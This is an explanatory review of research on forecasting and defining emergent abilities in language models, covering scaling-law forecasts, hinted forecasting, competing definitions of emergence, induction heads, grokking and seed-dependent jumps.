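score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the predicted few-shot threshold.

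The team tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formulas using only copies of the smallest model saved at different points in its training, all of which scored at or near chance. They then used the two larger models to find the actual threshold. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of it, the margin they counted as success.

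They then discarded the best-trained copies to see how early a forecast could still succeed. On MMLU, a forecast succeeded using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, but only 2.3 on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from still earlier copies failed, some by a wide margin, and on GSM8K one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

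A margin of 0.1 nats is also fairly generous. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to achieve a loss 0.15 nats lower than that of Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to an almost threefold difference in model size. The difference would be less for small models, whose loss falls faster as they grow.

The largest version of LLaMA 2 solved 0.16 percent of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve them would most likely appear at 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a larger model on the same data.

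The researchers also measured performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous metric based on the probability of the answer, instead of accuracy. The threshold remained, so all-or-nothing scoring alone can't explain those two jumps.

Snell and colleagues predicted the abilities of models trained with up to four times more compute, and they contrast this with OpenAI's prediction across a thousandfold increase. Both sides of the dispute could feel vindicated because the two groups were forecasting different things. OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems occasionally, so the company was forecasting how an existing ability would grow. Snell and colleagues were forecasting when an ability would first rise above chance, which is closer to what the 2022 paper had called unpredictable.

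### How many tasks follow a trend

The successful forecasts might have covered only convenient tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*) re-examined a broader sample of 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related benchmark scores to loss. Only 18, or 39 percent, closely followed the simple curve that such forecasts assume. On the other 28, the scores fell with scale, went up and down, jumped, were too noisy to read or showed no trend.

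Even the regular trends could depend on incidental choices. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text did better than models with the same loss trained on another. The order reversed when the researchers measured the loss on program code instead of web text. On CommonsenseQA, one research group found that scores rose and fell, while another found a clean trend. Their experiments differed in the number of answer options, among other things.

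The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks that fit one family of curves when all the results are already known, so it doesn't measure how often forecasts succeed. A task that jumps may fit another curve well. Lourie and colleagues found that some trendless results, such as those on the yes-or-no test BoolQ, came from looking at too narrow a range of models. They add that better techniques may overcome the problem. Still, their result shows that a forecaster can't assume a new task will follow a predictable trend.

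Lourie and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 project among the efforts that forecast in two steps, first predicting the loss on a task from compute and then predicting the score from that loss. Irregularities like those they describe make the second step unreliable, even when the first is accurate.

Forecasts are also limited by the gap in compute between the target model and the models used to predict it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecasts the pass rate of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, from smaller or less trained members of its family. Its forecasts were useful when these models came within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable.

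### New methods in 2026

Forecasters responded by using more information than a single loss or score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, by Hu and colleagues at New York University, replaced the usual fitted formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its past accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. This average doesn't show how well the network predicts the few tasks that jump.

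Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for early signs of ability by giving models expert solutions to hard problems and recording, at each token, measures such as how highly the model had ranked the token the expert used. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it has been given the steps before them.

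Combinations of these measures were used to rank 18 models on six reasoning benchmarks. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on general web text. In a separate test, the measures predicted accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. This is close to the surrogate metric Wei wanted in 2023. However, no single measure worked best on every benchmark, so the researchers had to learn the right combination from tasks whose scores they already knew.

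Loss was also harder to extrapolate from tiny models than the early scaling laws suggested. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They found no usable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Poor tuning therefore probably caused some of the irregularity that others had seen in small models.

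A law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters still held at 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit, but became unreliable at much larger sizes. Repeating the fit with fresh samples of training runs gave curves that were similar near the data but implied very different values for the lowest loss that scaling could reach. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but those models were probably much bigger than the ones in this fit, and larger models are less sensitive to their settings.

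Lourie and colleagues recommend a more modest use of small experiments, which is to compare model designs by their loss. As long as the training data stays the same, models with the same loss have much the same abilities, so a developer can choose the better design without knowing which abilities either will have. The comparison doesn't show whether the next model will be dangerous, and Lourie and colleagues still regard laws for benchmark scores as unreliable.

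### Forecasting with hints

The most impressive forecast so far came in November 2026. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made a task easy enough for small models and then extrapolated back to the original, much as Snell and colleagues had done. But instead of training the models on the task, they gave them hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden.

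Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints revealed more of the solution, even in models that scored almost nothing without them. Revealing more of the solution also had much the same effect as using more training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs needs to see half the solution to reach 20 percent accuracy, and one trained with 10²¹ FLOPs needs to see only 40 percent of it. If each further tenfold increase in compute reduces the hint needed by another tenth of the solution, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs will reach 20 percent accuracy without a hint.

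The researchers' formula expresses this exchange between compute and hints. C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

F is a floor for models that show no ability, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve, and the β values set its position and steepness. The forecaster fits all six numbers to small models at every level of help, then sets H to zero and C to the size of the large model.

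The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K without hints, every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5 and 2 percent, and the largest scored 25.9 percent. In this test, the hints came from a stronger model that had access to the solution and influenced the smaller model's choice of each token. The researchers forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of its compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low.

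They also tried the simpler hints on four families of released models, using competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Across all families and benchmarks, forecasts made with the hints had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted a score near 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent, while the forecast made with the hints was off by 3 points.

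The Delphi result depended on repeated training runs. When most levels of compute had only one run, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. This is unsurprising if identical models with different random seeds can acquire the same ability at different times, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem. The researchers made their forecasts when the large models already existed, so they could see which variants of the method worked.

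The main results leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, on the grounds that these are trivial to predict. But a bad method might forecast a jump in these cases, so leaving them out can hide false alarms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses this problem, though for a much simpler ability. It predicts when, during a single training run, a model will develop induction heads, components that help it continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. The experiments include runs designed so that the ability can't develop, so false alarms can be counted. The method also passed a blind test registered in advance.

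### What can be forecast, and how far ahead

The studies measured their errors in different ways, but most of them allow a comparison of how far ahead they looked.

| Study | What the forecaster needs | Lead in training compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Problems that small models sometimes solve | 1,000 times | No figure published |
| Hu and colleagues (2023) | Rare successes and many attempts | 2.6 times | 0.05 to 19 percent of the success rate |
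| Snell and colleagues | Examples for fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Within 0.1 nats |
| Patel and colleagues | Expert solutions | 18 times | About half that of other methods |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Worked solutions and a stronger model | 1,000 times | Within 3 percentage points |

Forecasts work best for tasks with written answers that a program can check, such as programming and mathematics. If small models succeed occasionally, or can succeed with hints, a forecaster may be able to predict the performance of models trained with a thousand times as much compute. Only OpenAI and the Delphi study have done so, however, and forecasts more typically extend to between two and a hundred times as much compute. A forecast extending to four times as much would not have reached from the second-largest version of GPT-3 to the largest.

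Scores on individual multiple-choice benchmarks are harder to predict. Snell and colleagues could predict when models would rise above chance on two of them, but only at short range. Predicting the actual score also requires accounting for the probability the model gives to the wrong options. Researchers can predict such scores much better from the new model's results on other benchmarks, but those results are available only after it has been trained.

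No method reliably predicts reversals like the one on Hindsight Neglect, or the point where progress begins to accelerate. In July 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence* still listed forecasting an emergence threshold from small-scale data and a model's internal variables as an open problem. The hinted forecasts partly answer it for mathematics, but they require a benchmark with known solutions, which would be hard to write for an ability such as deception.

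## New definitions of emergence, 2024 and 2025

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found at least four meanings of "emergent" in use. Some researchers called a property emergent if nobody had explicitly trained the model for it. Others meant that the model had learned it from its training text, which is nearly the opposite. A third meaning, from Wei and colleagues, was that large models have the property and small ones do not. The fourth added that the change had to be sharp and unpredictable, as in the mirage paper.

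Rogers and Luccioni objected to all four definitions. The first is almost impossible to establish, because nobody can reliably rule out that something in an enormous training text taught the model the property. They thought the second described only "learned properties". They also noticed a weakness in Wei's contrast between behaviours that are easy to forecast and those that aren't. OpenAI knew in advance which test it wanted to forecast for GPT-4 and had worked to make scaling predictable. Nobody had prepared for the BIG-bench tasks in that way, so part of the difference may come from how hard people had tried to make the results predictable.

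### Loss in place of model size

In March 2024, Du and colleagues proposed a definition of emergence that kept the threshold but ordered models by pre-training loss instead of size. Pre-training loss is a model's loss on the general text it trains on. Size had become an awkward measure because Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did better on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 despite using less compute.

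The team trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, which gives roughly 60 to 70 points per model, compared with three for PaLM. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The twelve tests, six in each language, ranged from general-knowledge questions to exams and mathematical word problems.

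Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. The question format is unlikely to explain this threshold, because RACE, a reading test with prompts much like MMLU's, didn't show one. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty made the difference, since RACE asks about an article in the prompt while MMLU requires outside knowledge.

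They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but it got no better than the guessing level of 0.75 until the models passed the threshold. This is stronger evidence against the mirage argument than the kink Wei had found in LaMDA's loss, because it uses far more data points. But it covers only two of the four tests, both multiple choice. They still scored GSM8K by exact match, though harsh scoring is more suspect there because the written answers are long.

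Du and colleagues also addressed an earlier finding by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues that the probability of correct options improves smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. They replied that the wrong options became more probable too, and that the two probabilities diverged only near the end of training. The early improvement therefore didn't make the models better at answering the questions.

Under the new definition, an ability is emergent when models with a lower loss have it and it is "not present in models with higher pre-training loss". This is consistent with the critics' point that a small model can have these abilities if it trains on enough text. It also supports Wei's side, because the threshold remains even under a finer metric.

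### Is a threshold in loss still a surprise?

Du and colleagues write the score as a function of the loss, L, with guessing set to zero:

score = f(L) if L is below the threshold η, and 0 otherwise

Here f rises as the loss falls. The formula does not require the score to jump at η, and in the experiments the score rose gradually from that point. The definition therefore requires a bend in the curve but not a steep rise, so it drops much of what "sharpness" meant in 2022.

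The threshold in loss corresponds to a threshold in size. With the amount of training text fixed, the loss follows a power law with a floor, L∞, and solving it for the number of parameters gives:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

N₀ and α are constants of the scaling law. A developer who knew η could calculate how large a model had to be for the ability to appear, so its appearance would not be a surprise. But small errors in η can lead to large errors in the calculated size. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and α is 0.3. If a forecaster expects the threshold to be 2.2 and it is actually 2.15, the model has to be 42 percent larger than planned. If they expect 1.9 and it is actually 1.85, the model has to be 2.6 times as large as planned, because the same reduction in loss requires a larger increase in parameters as the loss nears the floor.

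Finding η is harder. The 28 smaller models scored close to chance on the four threshold tests, so a laboratory with only those models could not have worked out the threshold of 2.2 from their scores. A threshold shared by all difficult tasks would help, but Du and colleagues found one shared by only four tests, and they warn that larger scales may not bring new tipping points at all. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues can estimate a threshold before models reach it, but only a short way ahead. Developers can also test saved copies of a model during training to see when an ability appears, which gives some warning before release but none before training starts.

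Even when a model's loss is predictable, it therefore remains uncertain which abilities will come with that loss, as Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss also depends on the tokenizer and the training text, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, so the figure of 2.2 means little for anyone else's models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found a more serious problem with using loss as the measure. They took Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Basque, and trained one version further on Basque alone and another on a mix of Basque and English, with English making up a fifth of the tokens.

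The table gives the results for two model sizes. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Elhady and colleagues designed Copain, a test in which the model must work out a rule, such as picking the largest of three numbers, from a few examples without written instructions.

| Model and further training | Perplexity on Basque text | Basque tests (% correct) | Copain (% correct) |
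|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| 13 billion, Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| 13 billion, Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2 | 29.4 |

The clearest case is the larger pair, in which the model trained only on Basque has a slightly lower loss on Basque text but scores seven points worse on tests in Basque. In the smaller pair, the model whose training included English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never had a similar rise.

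This limits the definition, because developers often change their training data, and two models with equal loss may then differ in the abilities the definition covers. It is consistent with what Du and colleagues measured, since all their models were trained on the same text.

The Copain scores suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model almost completely lost its ability to pick up a task from examples in the first few steps of training on Basque alone, which the loss had not shown. The model recovered only part of that ability. Adding English during just the first tenth of training prevented most of the damage.

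### Is it all learning from the prompt?

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, by Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues, appeared in 2023 and was presented at a leading language-technology conference in August 2024. It explains emergent abilities in general by in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The paper starts from a weakness of few-shot tests, which supply such examples. When a large model succeeds and a small one fails, the large one may be better at the task or only better at using the examples.

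Lu and colleagues separated the two by removing the examples. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tested knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall from memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, which requires skill with language but no reasoning.

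Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, are harder to explain this way because they can often do a task without seeing any examples. Lu and colleagues suggested that the extra training teaches a model to use in-context learning implicitly, with the instruction replacing the examples. They concluded that the supposed emergent abilities are "not truly emergent" and come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

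Three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, tested the suggestion about instructions in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with the originals. A tuned model's performance on a task without examples correlated significantly with the original's performance with examples. That fits the hypothesis, but the two versions of a model share everything they learned from general text, so one would expect them to succeed on similar tasks whatever the mechanism.

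The first experiment can be doubted for a different reason. An untuned model continues text, and a bare question may not make clear that the continuation should be an answer. The model could fail because it lacks the ability, or only because the prompt didn't elicit it.

Even if in-context learning explains the scores, it is unclear why they should no longer count as emergent. Bigoulaeva and colleagues write that a model can generalize from examples if it is "sufficiently large". That would make this an ability that large models have and small ones lack, which meets the 2022 definition. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives in-context learning as an example of an emergent capability.

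The explanation matters more for the number of surprises. If Lu and colleagues are right, scale brought one general ability, in-context learning, and most of the tasks listed as emergent are examples of it. A forecaster would then have only that ability to track. But models first succeed at the tasks on Wei and colleagues' list at very different amounts of compute, so measuring in-context learning would not be enough to predict which task they will succeed at next.

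### What Lu and colleagues' work meant for safety

The researchers' universities drew broad conclusions from the paper. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) calls language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", though people can still misuse them. It says they are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, said that the fear of a model doing something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous" was not valid, and that regulating AI over perceived existential threats would be premature.

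TU Darmstadt (2024) gave its own announcement a more careful headline, "Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all". Iryna Gurevych, who led the research there, said in both announcements that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She claimed only that the evidence did not support the emergence of complex thinking skills that people associate with specific threats.

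The experiments could not support a stronger claim than Gurevych's. They covered models available by 2023, and the prediction about reasoning soon failed. Berti and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions, better than human experts. Newer models like o3 are trained further with reinforcement learning to reason, which Lu and colleagues had not studied.

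The argument also has a gap that doesn't depend on newer models. An ability that appears only when a user supplies examples or instructions is still an ability, and a malicious user can supply them. Tracing an ability to in-context learning also doesn't make it predictable. Predicting it would require forecasting what the next model can do with a given prompt, and Lu and colleagues explained only the scores of existing models.

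### A change in description, not in score

Scientists who study complex systems had used the word "emergence" long before anyone trained a language model, and some of them thought both sides of the dispute were misusing it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, explain their usage with the example of a fluid. A physicist could describe the fluid by the position and momentum of every molecule, or could instead use fluid dynamics to predict its flow from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. Replacing many details with a few such quantities is called coarse-graining. Emergence in this sense means that a system has organized itself so that a much shorter description is enough to predict what it will do.

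This usage doesn't require anything to happen suddenly, which is why Krakauer and colleagues think a sudden rise in a score proves little. They give the example of a program that doesn't work at all until a programmer adds the last missing loop. Its performance then goes from nothing to perfect only because the program is finished. They are also wary of the comparison with freezing water, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interacting parameters and a vast amount of human writing.

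Training also makes it harder to show that a language model's abilities are emergent. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody adjusted its silicon and oxygen atoms to do this. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts. Language models, like brains and economies, are "knowledge-in" systems, whose parts adapt to a complex environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit human text. An impressive ability may simply reflect what was in that text, so researchers have to look inside the model to show that something emerged.

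Krakauer and colleagues list five kinds of evidence and expect at least some of them in any case of emergence:

- a new internal organization that comes with more parts and allows a simpler description
- a rapid transition that brings such an organization with it
- compressed internal representations that the system actually uses
- a new internal "alphabet" in which the system encodes regularities
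- abilities from one task that carry over to different ones

Krakauer and colleagues' possible example from language modelling is OthelloGPT, which involves neither scale nor a jump. Researchers trained this small model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call this emergent because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

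Under their standard, whether GPT-3's addition counts as emergent would depend on how the models calculate. It would be a candidate for emergence if the small versions had memorized scattered sums while the largest used a general procedure for carrying digits, even if the edit-distance curve were perfectly smooth. It would not be if all sizes used the same procedure and the larger ones made fewer slips, however steep the exact-match curve. Neither the mirage paper nor the 2022 paper provides a way to distinguish these cases. However, the standard is of little help in predicting what the next model will do, which was the practical question.

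Lubana and colleagues had tried to connect the two kinds of evidence. They call a capability emergent if performance on a task improves nonlinearly, if several tasks improve this way at the same time, and if the model at that point learns a structure in its data that the capability depends on. To test this, they trained models on an invented language with its own grammar and rules about which things can have which properties, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. Performance on narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once a model had learned the grammar and the rules.

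The third condition matters most, because the first two alone would not exclude a mirage. Exact-match scoring can make several scores bend upwards together if they all depend on the same per-token accuracy. The researchers know what structure there is to find in an invented language, but they would first have to guess it in ordinary text.

### An argument that everything is emergent

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík also wanted to look beyond the curves but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (August 2025), he argues that model size, metrics, loss and in-context learning are all side issues. He imagines that people had only ever built large models. Nobody could then define emergent abilities as those missing from smaller models, but the abilities would still need an explanation.

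Havlík argues that abilities belong to the network as a whole. No single neuron can recognize a cat, and nobody can derive from the behaviour of the separate neurons that the network will be able to. He borrows the philosopher Mark Bedau's phrase "underivability except by simulation", which means that the only way to find out what such a system will do is to run it, or in this case to train it. He concludes that these networks' abilities must be emergent.

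He uses the same idea against Lu and colleagues. He argues that examples in a prompt are patterns of activity inside the network, like any other input, so it makes no sense to credit the examples but not the model for a success. He is right that examples achieve nothing without a network that can use them, but it still makes sense to ask which inputs bring out an ability, and Lu and colleagues had tested that.

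Havlík's definition covers both smooth gains and sudden jumps, so it cannot settle the dispute between Wei and Schaeffer. Rogers and Luccioni had already remarked that emergence in the philosophers' sense would apply equally to a simple network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Havlík's kind of unpredictability also differs from the one in dispute, which is about whether abilities can be predicted from smaller models. OpenAI could not derive GPT-4's programming ability from its neurons, but it forecast the model's pass rate on programming problems by extrapolating from smaller models.

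### Does a smooth ability still count?

In their 2025 survey, Berti and colleagues ask whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but improves continuously under a finer one. They are unconvinced that the finer metrics settle the question. On their reading, the mirage paper counted a BIG-bench result as possibly emergent only if its breakthrough score was above 100. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get a breakthrough score of 8.5, though the last step looks like a jump. Even GPT-3's performance on addition exceeds 100 only when one includes its smallest models.

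The survey's own answer, which draws on Krakauer and colleagues, is that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it. Researchers should check whether such a mechanism tracks the ability, whether interfering with it changes the behaviour, and whether it predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have never been tested this way.

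Abstract reasoning is one of the better candidates for emergence. Berti and colleagues describe work by Yukang Yang and others, who found the same three-stage mechanism for handling abstract symbols in models from three families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters lacked a robust version of this mechanism and did poorly on the task. The ability and its mechanism seem to appear together as models get larger, although GPT-2's older design and different training text could also explain the difference.

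*From Approximation to Emergence* defines an ability relative to a series of models, a set of test items and a metric, so addition can be emergent under exact match but not under edit distance without contradiction. It treats emergence as a hypothesis to investigate rather than an explanation. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) argues instead that emergence which depends on the choice of metric is "not a reliable scientific concept", and returns to the older sense of order that arises from many simple parts.

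The table compares the main definitions. Lu and colleagues gave no formal definition, so their row states the test that their argument implies.

| What makes an ability emergent | Must it be sharp? | Must it be unpredictable? | Does the mirage argument touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones (Wei and colleagues) | Not by its wording, though the examples are | Presented as a consequence | Only the sharpness of the examples |
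| A sharp and unpredictable change with scale (the mirage paper) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absent at higher loss, present at lower loss (Du and colleagues) | No, a bend is enough | Presented as a consequence | Only if a finer metric shows ability above the threshold loss |
| Present without in-context learning, memory or knowledge of language (Lu and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Joint nonlinear gains on several tasks, with a newly learned structure behind them (Lubana and colleagues) | Partly, gains must be nonlinear | No | The gains, but not the structure |
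| A new, simpler internal description that predicts behaviour (Krakauer and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| A property of the whole network that nobody can derive from its neurons (Havlík) | No | Only in the sense of underivable | No |

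## Sudden changes across random seeds and within training, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can check whether something inside a model changes suddenly by saving copies of the model during training and comparing consecutive copies. Wei and colleagues had instead compared finished models of different sizes. Training on more text is also a form of scale, and saved copies of one model can be much closer together in scale than the eight sizes of GPT-3.

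### Induction heads

Three months before Wei and colleagues published their definition, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a sudden change early in the training of language models. The change involves attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that records, at each position, which token came before.

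The opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel mentions the Dursleys several times. After induction heads formed, models became much better at completing the name. They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference shows how much a model gains from extra context. It was less than 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed over the same period. All-or-nothing scoring can't have produced this rise, because the measure is a difference in loss.

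Models with a single layer never showed the jump, because the two heads have to work one after the other. When the researchers changed the design to give each position direct information about the previous token, one-layer models did learn from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For the largest models, the team had only 15 saved copies and ran no removal experiments, so the evidence there is correlational.

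Induction heads are good evidence that models can change suddenly, but they fit the 2022 definition poorly. Models of very different sizes went through the change at about the same point and gained about the same amount from context, so anyone who had seen it in a small model could have predicted it in a large one. The timing may also follow a formula. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified model, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

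The change may also look gradual at a finer level. In the controlled setting of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), loss fell suddenly as induction circuits formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the individual heads in that work developed gradually, and that their combined effect produced the sharp change.

### Grokking

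Grokking is a delayed jump in which a network gets its training examples right early but succeeds on new examples only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a small network during the delay. They trained it on addition modulo 113, in which counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The training data was 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of those right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data, then rose to nearly 100 percent.

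The finished network adds two numbers, a and b, much as one adds hours on a clock. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the two rotations. For each possible answer c, it then sums waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), using five main values of the frequency w. Every wave peaks when c is correct. With a single wave, wrong answers near the peak would score almost as high as the correct one, but with five frequencies only the correct answer scores high on every wave.

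Knowing this, the researchers could measure the mechanism earlier in training. They kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and calculated the loss, which they called the restricted loss. They also removed only those frequencies and calculated the loss on the training sums, which they called the excluded loss. If the network still relies on memorized sums, removing the frequencies raises this loss only slightly.

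| Passes through the data | What the hidden measures show | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorizes the training sums | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The clock mechanism gradually forms | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The network sheds its memorized solution | Drops suddenly |

The sudden improvement on new sums therefore came after thousands of passes of gradual change. This supports the mirage paper's idea of smooth progress beneath a jump. But the paper's remedy, softer scoring of the answers, wouldn't have revealed that progress, because the ordinary loss on new sums jumped too. The researchers had to analyze the inner workings of the finished network to find a measure that moved smoothly, and they say they still couldn't predict when the jump would come.

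The networks grokked only with weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero, or a similar constraint. With enough training data, the delay disappeared. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to large language models, whose training uses a different amount of data and repeats it a different number of times.

### Sudden steps in a smooth loss

The mirage argument starts from the premise that loss falls smoothly as models grow. But a smooth total loss can hide sudden changes in its parts, just as a steady average over many benchmark tasks can hide jumps on individual tasks.

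Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes by tracking the loss on individual examples and grouping those that changed together. They then split each example's loss according to the direction in which training was moving the parameters. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, the first method separated the digit positions. The second also identified carrying, which the total loss curves had hidden. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of the language model BERT, likewise suggests that a smooth loss curve can hide many abrupt changes.

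This makes a smooth loss curve weaker evidence of smooth learning, but it doesn't show how many of the hidden changes are abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues date each breakthrough to the point where improvement accelerates most, and even a gently bending curve has such a point. Their finding that the groups correspond to recognizable skills is more persuasive.

### The same model trained hundreds of times

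Graphs of scaling usually show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated the training at each size with many random seeds, which determine the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. On several tasks, the runs split into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed.

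| Task | Models | Seeds per setting | The two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting over sequences of length 60, after training on lengths up to 30 | 1 to 8 layers | 250 | Most long sequences right, or few |
| Adding 40-digit numbers, after training on up to 35 digits | 1 to 12 layers | 200 | High accuracy, or near zero |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters | 80 | At least 25 percent, or near zero |
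| Turning statements into questions | 6 layers | 80 | Near 100 percent, or near zero |

On the addition task, the smallest models all failed. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had at least three layers or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. Above it, the share of runs that succeeded and their average accuracy both grew gradually with size. But the most common result stayed near failure at first, then jumped to success as size increased.

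Improvement can therefore look sudden or gradual by luck on a graph with one run per size. On the counting task, the researchers found that scores jumped with one seed and climbed almost in a straight line with another, though the data and settings were the same. Using the same seed for a small and a large model doesn't make their starting points alike, so each curve is a series of separate random draws.

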